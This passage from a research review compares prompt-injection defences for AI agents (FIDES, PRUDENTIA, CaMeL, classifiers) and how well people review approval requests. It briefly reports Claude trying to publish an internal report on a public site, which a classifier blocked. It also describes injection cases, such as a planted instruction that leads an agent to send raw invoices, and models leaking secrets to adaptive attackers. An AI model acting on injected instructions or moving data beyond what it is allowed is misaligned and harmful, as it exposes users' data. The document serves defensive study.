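On average, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with rules, but 34 points lower than that of the basic agent without rules. Under attack, the gap between FIDES and the agent without rules shrank to 22 points because injections distracted that agent from its tasks.

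Travel is the exception because many travel tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal nothing to new readers, which never happened in these tasks. The rules therefore did not reduce the basic agent's task completion, and its small rise is probably due to chance. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o handled variables badly.

Bad handling of variables also explains most of the loss elsewhere. With its rules off, FIDES averaged 60.6%, so about 24 of the 34 lost points came from working with variables and 10 from the rules. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES with rules averaged 60.8%, 16 points more than the basic agent with rules. It was still 23 points behind the basic agent without rules, but only 6 of those points came from working with variables, and the other 17 came from the rules.

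A better model can't recover all of those 17 points, because about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks are data-dependent, meaning the planner has to see data before choosing its next step. FIDES with o1 completed 56.2% of the banking tasks and 54.3% of the Slack tasks, close to the shares that are not data-dependent (56.2% and 57.1%). To do much better in these two environments, an agent needs looser rules or a person who can approve exceptions.

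### Two measures of human approval

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, object that the usual comparison makes the agent with rules finish tasks without the user's help, while the basic agent runs every call as if somebody had approved it. Many real products ask the user for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve the rest.

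Their two measures make the approvals visible. Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be the number of times the agent needs a person during task *i*. The first measure, which they call HITL load (for "human in the loop"), adds these up over the tasks that the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ<sub>completed *i*</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>.

The second is the task completion rate within *k* approvals. For *n* tasks,

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *k*) ÷ *n*.

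Suppose an agent completes three tasks with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, then fails a fourth after requesting 6 approvals. Its load is 5, the total for the three completed tasks. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@∞, which allows any number of approvals, is 75%.

Kolluri and colleagues exclude the six requests in the failed task from the load, reasoning that a user would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. But the user would have to answer some of those requests first, so the load understates the interruptions, especially for an agent that often fails.

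Earlier papers compared the defended agent's TCR@0 with the undefended agent's TCR@∞. By that comparison, FIDES is 22 points behind with GPT-4o, since it completed 50.3% of tasks with no approvals and the basic agent completed 72.2% with unlimited approvals. If the basic agent must ask before every consequential action and also gets no approvals, it completes only 28.0%, which puts FIDES 22 points ahead.

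### PRUDENTIA

PRUDENTIA is an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES to reduce the number of approvals. FIDES's planner doesn't know the rules, so it sometimes breaks them when another route would have worked. PRUDENTIA keeps the same enforcement software but changes what the planner knows and can do:

1. Each tool's description states the rule for that tool, and the planner can see the label of its own context. It can therefore predict which calls will need approval.
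2. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents, and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.
3. When it opens the variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents as trusted. It can also open them without asking, but its context then becomes untrusted.

Endorsement lets the agent work through the ten-item to-do list described earlier with one approval instead of ten. For some tasks, it is better not to ask for endorsement. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The task only required displaying text, so the planner opened everything without endorsement and finished without interrupting the user.

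Endorsement relies heavily on one decision by the user. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list and the user misses it, the agent will carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar one-time release for confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

They tested PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo with four OpenAI models. The first table gives the share of tasks completed with no approvals.

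| Model | Basic agent | Basic agent with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The second gives the HITL load, with any number of approvals allowed.

| Model | Basic agent | Basic agent with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
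|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline claims are that PRUDENTIA completes up to 9 percentage points more tasks without user approval than FIDES does (with o3-mini) and needs up to 1.9 times fewer approvals (with o4-mini). The gains over FIDES were much larger with GPT-5, at 15.6 points more tasks completed without approval and 5.7 times fewer approvals. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA was worse than FIDES on both measures, so the design evidently needs a model that can reason about the rules.

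The GPT-5 result is the best evidence that protection need not reduce the number of tasks completed. With no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks, about the same as the basic agent with unlimited approvals (72.3%). PRUDENTIA's longer instructions and worked examples, which the basic agent didn't have, may explain part of this result. PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES also shrinks to 79.5% against 72.7% if the user will answer one approval request per task.

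PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. No attack succeeded with any of four models, the agent needed no approvals, and it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what strangers wrote.

### How well people review requests

All these results assume that the user approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one. Experiments with real people give little support for that assumption.

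Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding task in which one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

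Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these figures to justify replacing approval requests with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and might have been more careful at work. Still, the fall over a session fits what users report. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent run without asking for approval.

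People catch a larger share of unsafe requests when such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. A real user might see one bad request in hundreds, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably closer to everyday use.

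Yan's study also casts doubt on the idea that fewer approval requests make people more careful. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up for approval. The rules did not reliably save time once the time spent setting them was counted. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so differences between participants may explain part of the result.

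The content of approval requests seems to matter more than their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

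| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall drop is large. Labels already contain much of what the better displays showed, so an agent with labels could ask fewer and better questions. It would still need a reliable record. Hossain and colleagues' tracking software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a user who sees no warning about the violations it missed may trust the request more than before.

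None of these studies tested endorsement. People may take endorsement more seriously than a routine request, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual calls. But they may reject many of those plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

The evidence on fatigue also suggests a different baseline for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues compared it with a basic agent that asks before each consequential action, because products worked that way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to asking the user is often a model that reviews the calls, and that users have little control over this model. Since August 2026, such a model has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. A company choosing a defence today may therefore need to compare data-flow labels with a classifier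 that rarely interrupts but misses some dangerous calls.

### Tokens, turns and time

Hiding text from the planner takes extra model calls. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, a task with GPT-4o cost 0.7 cents for the basic agent with labels, 2.2 cents for FIDES and 4.7 cents for PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, the average number of turns rose from 4.5 for the basic agent to 5.7 for FIDES and 9.6 for PRUDENTIA, so PRUDENTIA probably takes about twice as long as the basic agent. They had not tried to reduce the cost or the number of turns.

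PRUDENTIA's cost in money matters less than it seems, because at a wage of $30 an hour, a 16-second approval costs about 13 cents, nearly three times what a whole task cost with PRUDENTIA. The delay is harder to dismiss when a user is waiting for an answer.

Token use varies widely with the design. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while one based on FIDES added 29.6 times for a similar completion rate. CaMeL writes its plan once, whereas FIDES sends the whole history back to the planner at every step. On AgentDojo, however, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, the most of any defence compared in *AgentSys* (2026). Tool-Guard, a defence against poisoned tool descriptions in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), used about 1.45 times the tokens of an undefended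 agent.

### Writing the labels and policies

Someone also has to supply the labels and rules. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers that label each tool's results, and assigned one of three policies to each of the 27 tools that can have effects or reveal data. They also adjusted the planner's instructions by hand, using the office tasks. This work is manageable for four simulated environments, but a company would have to repeat it for every service it connects and check the labels and rules when a service changes.

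Some labels are guesses. The researchers inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, which blocks some legitimate messages because the owner may have shared the email more widely. The researchers also suggest that a company could relabel an untrusted document as trusted if an injection detector finds no injection in it. This would save work, but the security guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector.

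A model could write some of the policies. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting things, from their descriptions alone. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on these categories failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it shouldn't have. Yan concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The model could still draft policies for a person to correct.

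*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. But isolation also takes work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Current models and adaptive attackers

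*The Devil in the Context* (2026) confirmed that a selection of AgentDojo's original injections no longer works on a recent model, even without a defence. Newly generated attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, a detection method unrelated to the connector research described earlier, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 cases, so probably only two more attacks succeeded with PromptArmor than with CaMeL.

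On those figures most companies would choose the detector, but the choice is less clear if attackers can adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences that rely on detection or training, using a small Qwen model. Some had low attack success rates against fixed injections, but the rates rose to as much as 50.0% once the attacker could revise an injection after seeing the result.

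*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an AI attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all the secrets they held. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter did much better than *MCPHunt*'s redaction guard, probably because every response had to pass through the filter. In a preliminary test of another defence outside the model, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded no more often than fixed ones (2.6% and 4.2% respectively).

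Enforcing rules in code helps only if the rules cover the attack. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent, which writes rules for tools and their arguments, to agents that run shell commands. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attacks on any of five models. Progent also cut the number of useful results by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits these findings to its own adaptations, so they don't show that the original systems fail. But a company that installs such a system would also be adapting it, and could lose many useful results for little protection.

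For the newest models, the attack success rate without any outside defence can be very low. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. With the auto mode classifier on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With all permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with its own automatic review on and 19.03% with full access. The attackers had tuned their injections to an older Claude model, so these rates don't measure how well attacks adapted to the newer models would work.

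A model that resists injections can still leak data by mistake. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. A permitted-flow rule would also have blocked it if someone had labelled the report as internal. The classifier did not need a label, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.
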